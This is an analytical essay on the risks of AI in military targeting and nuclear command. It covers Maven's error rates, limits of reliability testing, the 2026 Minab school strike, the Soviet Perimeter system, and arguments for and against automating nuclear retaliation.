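A system's accuracy can depend heavily on conditions. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, it fell below 30%. The figures are too old to be a guide to the current software, and misidentifying an object does not always lead to a mistaken strike. But a commander who knew only the 60% average would have greatly overestimated Maven's accuracy in bad weather.

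In war, the enemy also changes the conditions. Iranian units that survive the first week have reason to move, hide or set up decoys, so the software faces harder cases than those on which it built its record. By July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Any targets added after that were probably less obvious, so the first month's error rate would be a poor guide to them.

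Software updates create a similar problem, because an update may repair one fault and introduce another. Decisions made with the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one. A record of 30,000 decisions may also amount to fewer than 30,000 separate tests. If many of the targets come from one old database, a single kind of fault could affect hundreds of them.

### What testing cannot establish

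Some systems need error rates far below 1 in 10,000. In aircraft control, for example, engineers have aimed for a chance of failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion on a flight of one to ten hours. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how long testing would take to show that software meets this standard in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

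A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before it failed. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

Finding and repairing faults doesn't solve the problem, because each remaining fault is rarer than the one before and takes longer to appear. Butler and Finelli used results from an earlier experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested and corrected six programs. In one program, five rounds of repair cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have needed to remove about 17 faults to reach the required level. Finding the last one would have taken 42 years, even if the program was slow, handling one input a minute,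 and tests ran 1,000 times faster than normal operation.

Engineers also can't reach the target by combining several less reliable programs, unless they can show that the programs very rarely fail together. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and engineers could easily conclude that the programs fail independently. So although testing can show that software isn't reliable enough, it can't show that software is extremely reliable.

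Computing has become much cheaper since 1991, which weakens part of this argument. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system, but a developer today could run 100,000 copies of a program on simulated data. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours of testing without a failure, which 100,000 copies would complete in under two weeks.

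However, simulated hours count only if the inputs resemble the real ones and the tester knows the right answer to each. For missile warning, neither is assured. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises and that peacetime data is different. By running more copies on the same simulation, testers would learn more about the simulation, but not about what sensors would detect in a crisis. A mathematical proof that the program does what its designers specified would reduce the testing needed, but their specification could leave out an unusual reflection or a new kind of missile.

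If the acceptable error rate for a targeting tool is 1 in 10,000, testers can check whether the tool meets it, provided they can obtain suitable cases. A nuclear warning tool may need to be so reliable that no feasible test could prove it was good enough. Frequent use of AI in conventional war therefore does little to justify confidence in nuclear warning software, even if the same company supplies both.

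### How errors become ordinary

Frequent success can also make the people who check targets less attentive. If one target in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 a day will see a wrong one about once every 200 working days. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had a system that was almost always right.

The other problem is time. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. Staffing is part of the reason. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or about 21 people each working one eight-hour shift. Spending an hour on each takes 125 people. A large military could find that many people, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90% the teams that help commanders check that targets are military and compile lists of sites not to strike.

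Nuclear weapons also carry a taboo that AI targeting lacks. Any nuclear explosion in war would be the first in more than 80 years, and every government would notice it, whereas a mistaken conventional strike is one strike among thousands. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but there is no tradition of giving up a system because it contributed to one mistake.

The taboo may help explain why nuclear false alarms got so much attention. The failures of June 1980 killed nobody, yet the defence secretary explained them to the president and the Senate published a review that October. People fighting a war have to divide their attention among many routine errors and the war's other demands.

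### The strike on Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, which stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval facility in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, and that a preliminary American inquiry found US forces likely responsible.

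The mistake began years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, explains that the military had once classified the building as part of the naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

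Target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine, was another chance to catch the mistake. Its purpose is to check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Nobody has publicly established whether commanders used it for Minab. Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command that failed to verify its intelligence had no excuse.

Accounts disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who had outdated information and did not compare old and new pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials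 involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The officials described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

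Even Claude's general role in the campaign is unclear. The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says that Claude does not directly create targets and helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Maven's role is better documented. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposed which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with which weapon.

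Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a position between these accounts. It argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but carried it into operations at great speed, leaving fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible, and it makes the two main accounts compatible, since people could have left the wrong entry in the database and then trusted a system that used it.

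It is harder to determine whether a slower process would have saved the school. People had reviewed the building several times before the war, presumably with more time than they had on its first day, and had missed the change, which counts against speed as the main cause. But the analyst's note and public sources contained the correct information, and an officer with an hour and instructions to look for it might have found it. There is strong evidence that outdated data caused the strike, but the evidence that AI contributed comes mainly from unnamed officials describing a review that nobody outside government has been able to read.

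Software might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could automatically compare targets with a public service such as Google Maps and flag suspicious ones for a person to examine. The check would not depend on the military's database, and one program could run it on every target every day. Larry Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. Palantir now emphasises civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

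### An inquiry without published findings

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed further examination. In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", and in July members of Congress demanded its release.

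In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Minab school report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It was still unpublished in late November.

The military may have corrected its databases privately, so the delay does not prove that it learned nothing. But the delay prevents outsiders from checking, and other armed forces adopting similar tools cannot learn from the case. It also leaves the error rate unknown. If Minab was the only wrongly chosen target on the first day, the rate that day was about 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate in the earlier example. If it was the only one in the first month, the rate was 1 in 13,000. Either assumption could be wrong, because journalists reported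 the destruction of other civilian buildings, although the White House maintained that all the targets were legitimate military ones.

### When a routine error could draw in a nuclear power

Most mistaken strikes will not involve a nuclear-armed state. The expected number of crises with one is the number of targets struck multiplied by the error rate, the share of errors that harm a nuclear power's people or forces, and the chance that its government's response leads to a crisis. Suppose a force strikes 13,000 targets a month for a year and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, or about 16 in total. If 1 in 100 of those errors harms a nuclear power, and 1 in 10 such incidents causes a crisis, the chance of a crisis that year is about 1.6%. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it is about 14%.

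The last two factors depend heavily on where and when the error happens. Iraq's government condemned the strikes of February 2024 and said they hit Iraqi security forces. Russia had troops in Syria at the time, and an error that killed Russian soldiers would have been much more dangerous. A strike on a radar or command post that a country also uses for its nuclear forces would be even worse, because the country's leaders might think someone was trying to disarm them.

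A nuclear power can also tolerate such an error. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had misidentified the target and used outdated maps. Many people in China did not believe this, but their government responded with protests and diplomatic measures rather than force. But this was a single strike, and the two countries were not on the verge of war. Two or three such strikes in a month during a confrontation over Taiwan would be harder to accept as accidents, and a force with high exposure is more likely to make several such errors close together.

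An error might also affect nuclear decisions through shared information, even if it does not lead to a strike. The AI-assisted false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 got as far as military planning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking all its forces relies on AI to analyse incoming information. The strategy also includes plans to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. Such a link could let a routine mistake reach people who advise on nuclear decisions, even if targeting software does not feed into missile warning.

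Commanders can reduce the danger without slowing the whole campaign. If ten of the day's 1,000 targets are near a nuclear power's forces, diplomats or ships, a separate team could spend several hours on each. But the team needs to know which ten, and a list of protected sites can be as outdated as the entry for the school in Minab. The other government often knows best where its people are. American and Russian officers kept a telephone line open during the war in Syria to avoid accidental clashes. But a government that fears an attack may not want to reveal where its forces are.

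## Automating retaliation to strengthen deterrence

If fear of retaliation explains why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, the danger is greatest when an attacker thinks its target might not retaliate. A surprise strike could kill everyone entitled to give the order, or cut them off from their forces. The survivors might also see no point in killing millions more people once their own country was destroyed. A government can try to stop attackers from counting on either outcome by automating retaliation, so that a machine launches nuclear weapons, or passes on the authority to launch them, once set conditions are met.

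The strongest argument that deterrence offers for removing a human decision step is that automation makes retaliation more certain, and an attacker who is sure of retaliation will not attack. Ideally, then, the machine never acts. The argument does not require it to have better judgement than a president. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". According to the Kirkus Reviews notice of David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, Soviet commanders worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience, and pushed for a design run by computer.

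### Perimeter, from activation to launch

The Soviet system was called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. In that account it worked in five steps:

1. In a crisis, the general staff switched the system on by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
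2. Devices at the station registered any break in contact with the general staff and any nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If both occurred, the equipment put together a launch order, complete with codes, and transmitted it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Rockets at those sites recorded the order, launched automatically and broadcast it during a 30-minute flight over the country's missile fields.
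5. Missiles that received the broadcast launched without any action by their crews.

On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what seemed an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket carrying the launch order, and the second was an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan that launched on receiving it. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it provides little evidence of how the sensors would have performed in a war.

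Accounts differ on how much Perimeter left to people. Blair mentions a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" at the radio station. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, says three officers in a bunker would launch the command rockets. Schwartz and Horowitz say the system handed launch authority to an official in the bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, also describes three duty officers, but adds that the system could order a launch automatically or semi-automatically, depending on the setting.

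The system's status is also uncertain. Beudot says it entered service in 1985, while other writers say the late 1980s. Horowitz notes doubts about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, has said that it still works and that Russia has improved it.

If the officers in the bunker had real authority, Perimeter moved the decision to authorise a launch from Moscow to them, and they could still refuse. If they only carried out procedures, the general staff had in effect authorised the launch when it switched the system on, before any attack. Most accounts include somebody in the bunker, so Perimeter is a weak precedent for a machine that launches nuclear weapons entirely by itself.

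The United States dealt with the same fear by delegating authority to people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions closely resembled Perimeter's, but a commander had to judge whether they were met.

### A reason to wait

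Gizmodo gives a more reassuring explanation of Perimeter, as a safeguard against Soviet leaders launching unnecessarily. A leader who receives an uncertain warning, and who may be dead in ten minutes, is under pressure to launch at once. With Perimeter switched on, the leader can wait to see whether anything explodes, because the system could still retaliate if the leader were killed. This would also explain why Moscow kept Perimeter secret, since it could restrain Soviet leaders without other countries knowing about it.

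The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Perimeter guaranteed only that someone or something would give the order. It did not protect the missiles, so a leader who expected to lose them on the ground still had a reason to launch early. Yesin seems to have thought so too. Even though Russia had modernised Perimeter, he said in an interview translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes.

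No known false alarm shows whether Perimeter helped leaders to wait. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came more than a year before the Perimeter test that Blair describes. Switching the system on in a crisis also creates a danger. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis.

### An American Dead Hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who worked in nuclear education for the US Air Force, suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system to automate retaliation. Their argument, in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, begins with shrinking warning times. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and radar might not detect a stealthy one at all. They feared that a president would not have time to decide before the attack destroyed the network that carries launch orders.

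They set out four options:

- build forces that can absorb a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways
- strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent
- place weapons near an opponent's borders, so that it faces the same time pressure and agrees to negotiate
- let AI detect an attack, choose among responses that the president has approved in advance, and direct the forces

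The fourth would remove more human steps than Perimeter did. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack. The president would still authorise the responses, but perhaps months before an attack and without knowing its circumstances. Software would take over the input and checking steps, where officers stopped the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

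Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI's failures were "numerous" and that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot learn nuclear war that way. In March 2024 they published a second article on the subject in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the new Russian weapons change little. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so the president would have more time to respond. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can reach a port but not a headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but they already could during the Cold War.

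O'Brien also doubted that the software's data would be reliable. Before a crisis, an opponent has a strong incentive to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy the sensors or the networks behind them. A Go program, by contrast, always has the correct position of every piece. O'Brien did want AI to help analysts, and gave an example from 1962. American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis was over.

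Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man, since AI was only one of the four options. He argued that people expect perfection from AI but not from humans, who suffer from stress, bias and groupthink, and that AI's limits in 2019 might not last. AI has since become far more capable, as he suggested it might, but there are still no real nuclear attacks to test it on.

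Lowther also wrote that the United States had avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of security rather than perfect individuals, and that AI would need the same layers. This argument supports adding AI as one more layer, but it does little to justify a system that detects an attack, chooses the response and directs the forces, because a single fault could then pass through every layer.

### Threats tested on the public and on Members of Parliament

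Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether an automated nuclear threat is more persuasive than an ordinary one. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the scenario, President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

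In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would have the final say, and AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, used the second experiment's wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because the sample was so small, each MP read both threats, in random order.

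| Participants | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | About 39% for both threats | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

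In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other threat. But 42% to 47% of each group supported military action.

The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. Automation made them less willing to defend Estonia, even though they did not think it made a deliberate or accidental launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought they could more easily justify to voters a decision to back down if the threat was unprecedented. The experiment did not test either explanation. Either way, the MPs' answers do not support the theory's central claim that automation works by making a threat more believable.

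In a later article on the experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and acknowledge that the results were inconsistent. They also caution that the findings may not apply outside a crisis. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), included a third kind of threat, which did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Compared with this vague threat, the automated threat increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a country that makes automated threats may later face a better-armed opponent. Compared with an explicit nuclear threat that left Putin in control, the automated threat had no significant effect on either.

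The experiments are indirect evidence for Lowther and McGiffin's argument. They tested whether Britain would join a conventional war under a nuclear threat, not whether a government would call off a surprise nuclear attack because it expected a machine to retaliate.

### The same machine as a weapon of blackmail

In the Estonian scenario, the aggressor has the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz compare such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Giving up control in this way works as well for a country seizing its neighbour's territory as for one protecting its own.

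Ordinary nuclear threats seem to be poor tools for seizing territory. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Sceptics of nuclear coercion cite the war that followed as a case where it failed. If the British results generalize, automation might make such threats somewhat more effective.

Whether an automated launch system serves deterrence or blackmail depends mostly on what triggers it. According to Blair, Perimeter's conditions were nuclear explosions and the loss of the general staff, so Moscow could hardly have used it to keep NATO out of a conventional war. A system that reacts to warning data could have almost any trigger, including the take-off of strike aircraft. Its owner could also change the trigger in software, and other countries might not know.

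The steering-wheel tactic also works only if just one driver uses it. If Russia had automated its response to NATO aircraft and NATO had automated its response to a Russian launch, one mistaken detection could start a nuclear exchange that neither government had chosen.

### Would an attacker know and believe it?

A retaliatory system cannot deter anyone if it is kept secret, as the title character points out in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Lowther and McGiffin write that once the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If they are right, Perimeter may have had some of its intended effect, but they give no evidence that it caused the change.

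Rivals have reason to doubt a government that announces an automated retaliation system. The government will not show them the source code, in case they find a weakness, and it has an incentive to bluff, since a bluff offers the deterrent benefit without the danger of a real system. Rivals also know that leaders dislike giving up control. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that leaders would be less willing to hand a computer the decision to launch nuclear weapons than any other decision, though it acknowledges that Perimeter is a counterexample.

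A government could try to make its threat believable by demonstrating the system or staking its reputation on a public statement, and Schwartz and Horowitz think that even a partly believed threat could work. But the participants in their study read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, and real governments would rarely have such confirmation. Any sensible leader would also want an override, but an opponent who suspects that one exists has less reason to believe that the launch is automatic.

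A rival that believes a state has automated its retaliation has a reason to attack the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some teams learned of a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. Many of those teams exploited it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams that had such a weakness to exploit launched a nuclear attack.

### How rare mistaken launches would have to be

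Automated retaliation makes nuclear war less likely only if it prevents more attacks than it starts by mistake. Suppose a country faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a surprise attack on its leaders, and automated retaliation would halve that chance. It would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average, so mistaken launches would have to be rarer than that. By the rule of three, showing from experience that they are, with 95% confidence, would take 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch.

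A government could switch the machine on only in crises, as the Soviet Union apparently planned to do with Perimeter. This would reduce the time in which a mistake could happen, but the machine would be on when sensors and communications are most likely to give misleading signals.

The safety of an automated retaliation system depends heavily on what triggers it. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would not have triggered a system that retaliates only after nuclear explosions, because nothing exploded. A system that acts on warnings would have had to reject all three. Comparing displays with sensor data would not have exposed the 1983 error, because the satellites themselves were wrong.

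Perimeter could still have misfired, and RAND lists a false indication of attack from the system as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict. A large earthquake might have affected both of its conditions by disturbing seismic sensors and cutting the lines to Moscow, though sensors for light or radiation would have shown no explosion. In a conventional war, an enemy might have cut the lines deliberately. One accidental nuclear explosion nearby could then have met the other condition and, in Blair's account, set off a massive salvo.

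Another Soviet computer program shows how biased data can distort a machine's output. VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but its operators fed it selective information that tended to confirm their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz say that this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. VRYAN could only advise, but if it had controlled missiles, the same bias could have caused it to launch them.

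### What submarines already provide

A country that can retaliate from the sea gains much less from automation. O'Brien points out that some American missile submarines are always on patrol. Lowther and McGiffin correctly object that a second strike means the enemy has already carried out a first one. But submarines can deter that first strike, without a computer deciding to launch, by persuading the enemy that it would be suicidal.

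Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make submarines easy to find. Underwater drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, yet they are small, have little power and cannot easily communicate through water. Covering even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take a huge number of sensors. Mobile land-based missiles are also hard to destroy because an attacker would have to locate them all at once and hit them before they moved.

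The better argument for automation is that submarines need orders to launch, and Lowther worries that cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses and missiles could disable the network that carries those orders. But a government can deal with this without automating the decision to retaliate. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications and letters of last resort, the sealed instructions that British prime ministers write for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. These arrangements have their own risks, since an officer who can launch without a fresh order might do so wrongly.

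They also leave room for the hesitation that Soviet commanders feared, but that would give an attacker little reassurance. Suppose four submarines survive and each captain has a 30% chance of refusing to fire. If the captains decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8%. Shared training or doubts would make it higher, but an attacker would still be risking its cities on all four refusing.

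If submarines already reduce the chance of a surprise attack to 1 in 100,000 a year, an automated retaliation system that halves that chance would prevent, on average, one attack every 200,000 years. The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable to be worthwhile.

### Which states will be tempted

If Horowitz is right that states unsure of their second-strike capability will take greater risks with automation, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States to automate retaliation. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon fits this pattern, because Moscow sees its conventional forces as weaker and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Autocratic governments may have another motive, because a ruler who distrusts the army might prefer a machine to officers who could disobey.

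Horowitz calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer. The one historical case fits only partly, because the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, and still built Perimeter for fear of losing its leaders. Confidence in the command system may therefore matter as much as confidence in the weapons.

If the prediction is right, the states most likely to automate retaliation are badly placed to do it safely. A country with a small arsenal probably has fewer independent sensors, and its neighbours' missiles may arrive within minutes. Better AI surveillance of mobile launchers could add to the temptation to automate, because the launchers' owners would be less sure of being able to retaliate.

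Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a binding agreement against automated launch, though they accept that it might be impossible to verify. Horowitz expects the states that fear a disarming strike to be the least willing to sign. More survivable forces would reduce those states' interest in automation, but North Korea's rivals would then have to tolerate missiles and submarines they would rather be able to destroy.

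## Which readings of the record support removing human steps

Arguments for taking people out of nuclear decisions may be based on deterrence, the false alarms, the success of safety devices or the part that luck played. Writing out each argument's premises makes it easier to see which of the four kinds of human decision step it applies to.

### People caused some of the alarms

1. People caused false alarms in nuclear warning systems.
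2. A system with fewer people in it has fewer human mistakes.
3. Therefore, removing people would make a mistaken nuclear war less likely.

People helped cause the alarms of November 1979 and 6 June 1980 by running tests on live computers, but the alarm of 3 June 1980 began with a faulty chip and the one in September 1983 with sun glare.

The people at fault worked at input steps, while the officers who stopped the alarms worked at checking steps. A system without either group would still have had the bad chip and the sun glare, with nobody to catch them. The argument therefore doesn't support removing human checks.

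Even at input steps, removing people doesn't eliminate human mistakes, because someone still has to write the software, choose its training data and install its updates. After 1979, NORAD solved its problem by moving tests to a separate site, which did not require removing anyone.

The argument for removing human steps is stronger in conventional targeting, where much of the work of preparing data is clerical. An analyst's correction about the school in Minab never reached the official target database, and software that copied it automatically would have removed one chance for someone to forget. That is a good reason to automate data transfer, but it has no bearing on who should approve a strike.

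### Engineered safeguards worked

1. Engineered devices have prevented accidental and unauthorised nuclear explosions.
2. AI systems are engineered devices too.
3. Therefore, we can trust AI systems with decisions that people now make.

Coded locks show the flaw in this reasoning. A coded lock, or permissive action link, prevents a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, when officials worried that somebody there might use a weapon without permission.

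A lock only checks whether the code entered is correct. It doesn't need information about whether an attack is under way or whether using the weapon would be wise. It also can't set off the weapon by itself. The weapon is useless if the lock fails shut. If the lock fails open, someone still has to try to set the weapon off for it to explode.

Decades of success with devices that block launches are no evidence about devices that can start them. A lock can't make an explosion more likely, because the weapon explodes only if someone tries to use it and enters the right code. A machine with authority to launch might prevent some attacks through deterrence, but in any given crisis it can only add to the ways a launch can happen, because missiles launch if either the president or the machine orders it.

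The history of locks on nuclear weapons does support using AI to add one more condition that must be met before a launch. For example, a program could hold up a launch order when the sensors disagree, while the president still makes the decision. But each added condition makes genuine orders more likely to fail. If each of five conditions wrongly blocks 1% of genuine orders, about 5% of them will not get through.

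Locks come closest to replacing the people who carry out launch orders. Missile crews mainly guard against forged or unauthorised orders, and a lock that opens only with a code from the top of the chain of command does part of the same job. A government could replace the crews with locks and an automatic relay and lose almost no protection against false alarms, but it would lose other protection. Launching an American squadron's missiles without authority now takes the cooperation of at least two crews, whereas a single flaw in a shared relay might launch all 50.

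### Survival was luck

1. The world avoided nuclear war partly because the right people happened to be on duty.
2. Nobody can arrange for that to happen next time.
3. Therefore, machines should replace those people.

Anyone who accepts the first two statements should want to rely less on being rescued, but replacing the rescuers is only one way to do that. Imagine a country that receives one dangerous false warning every ten years and whose officers fail to catch one in ten of them. Its risk of a mistaken launch is 1% a year. Any of these changes would reduce it to 0.1%:

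- replacing the officers with software that fails to catch only one false warning in 100
- keeping the officers and adding an independent check that catches nine-tenths of what they miss
- lowering the alert level, which makes forces less ready to launch at short notice, so that in nine cases out of ten the truth comes out before anyone has to decide

The three changes require different evidence. To justify replacing the officers, a government has to show that the software misses no more than one false warning in 100, although it would encounter only ten dangerous ones in a century. An added check can help even if it is mediocre. A lower alert level helps even if neither officers nor software get better at judging warnings, though some ways of lowering it could set off a race to rearm in a crisis. The luck reading therefore fits all three policies, but it fits replacement least well because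 replacement relies most on untested software. On that reading, 81 years without nuclear war prove little about the officers, so a few more decades without one would not prove the software reliable either.

### Only the total probability matters

1. The safety of a nuclear command system depends on how likely it is to launch by mistake.
2. A human step is valuable only if it makes a mistaken launch less likely.
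3. Therefore, if a system would be safer without a human step, that step should go.

Saltini and Pan (2024) come close to supporting the removal of human steps, though they don't call for it. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, they argue that a promise of human control creates a false sense of security because it does not guarantee any level of safety. They would prefer to set a target for the outcome, as regulators of nuclear power stations do.

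American regulators once told reactor designers which safety features to include. After a major study in 1975, they began estimating the odds of different accidents, and by 1986 they had set a goal of fewer than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. They illustrate the approach with a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a rip-cord or an automatic device opens it. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest that states agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below a set level, such as 1 in 10 million a year.

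They would estimate that risk with an event tree, which starts with a failure and branches at each barrier that might stop it. In their example, an AI system hallucinates data about a threat that does not exist. Other systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, operators may check it against the original early-warning data. If that fails too, the false data passes up the chain and becomes the basis for recommending a strike.

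They give no probabilities, so this example uses invented ones to show how the method works. The hallucination happens once a year, and automatic correction fails one time in 100. Operators then miss the error one time in 50, and a leader who receives the recommendation orders a launch one time in 100. Multiplying these gives a mistaken launch once in 500,000 years, or 20 times the target rate. The next example replaces the operators with a second program.

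| Who or what does the second check | Errors missed, of those the first check missed | Chance of a mistaken launch in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500,000 |
| A program with independent faults | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| A program that shares faults with the first check | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

Replacing the operators makes the system 20 times safer in one case and five times more dangerous in the other, even if both programs look equally accurate when tested alone. The argument is therefore valid, but it doesn't give a government enough reason to remove a human step until somebody has measured how often the checks fail together.

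That comparison is feasible for some steps. If a change affects only one branch, the rest of the tree cancels out of the comparison. If the new program caught all of about 150 realistic errors that had slipped past the first check, that would be enough, by the rule of three, to show that it misses no more than one in 50. But a change at one branch can affect another. If the leader came to trust the new system so much that a false recommendation led to a launch one time in ten, the twentyfold improvement would shrink to twofold.

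Showing from direct experience that a system meets the target of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million years. Analysts would instead have to estimate the branches separately, and there is no data on how often a president acts on a false recommendation. They would also need to think of every way a mistake could begin. If they overlooked one path with a risk of 1 in a million a year, the risk from that path alone would be ten times the target.

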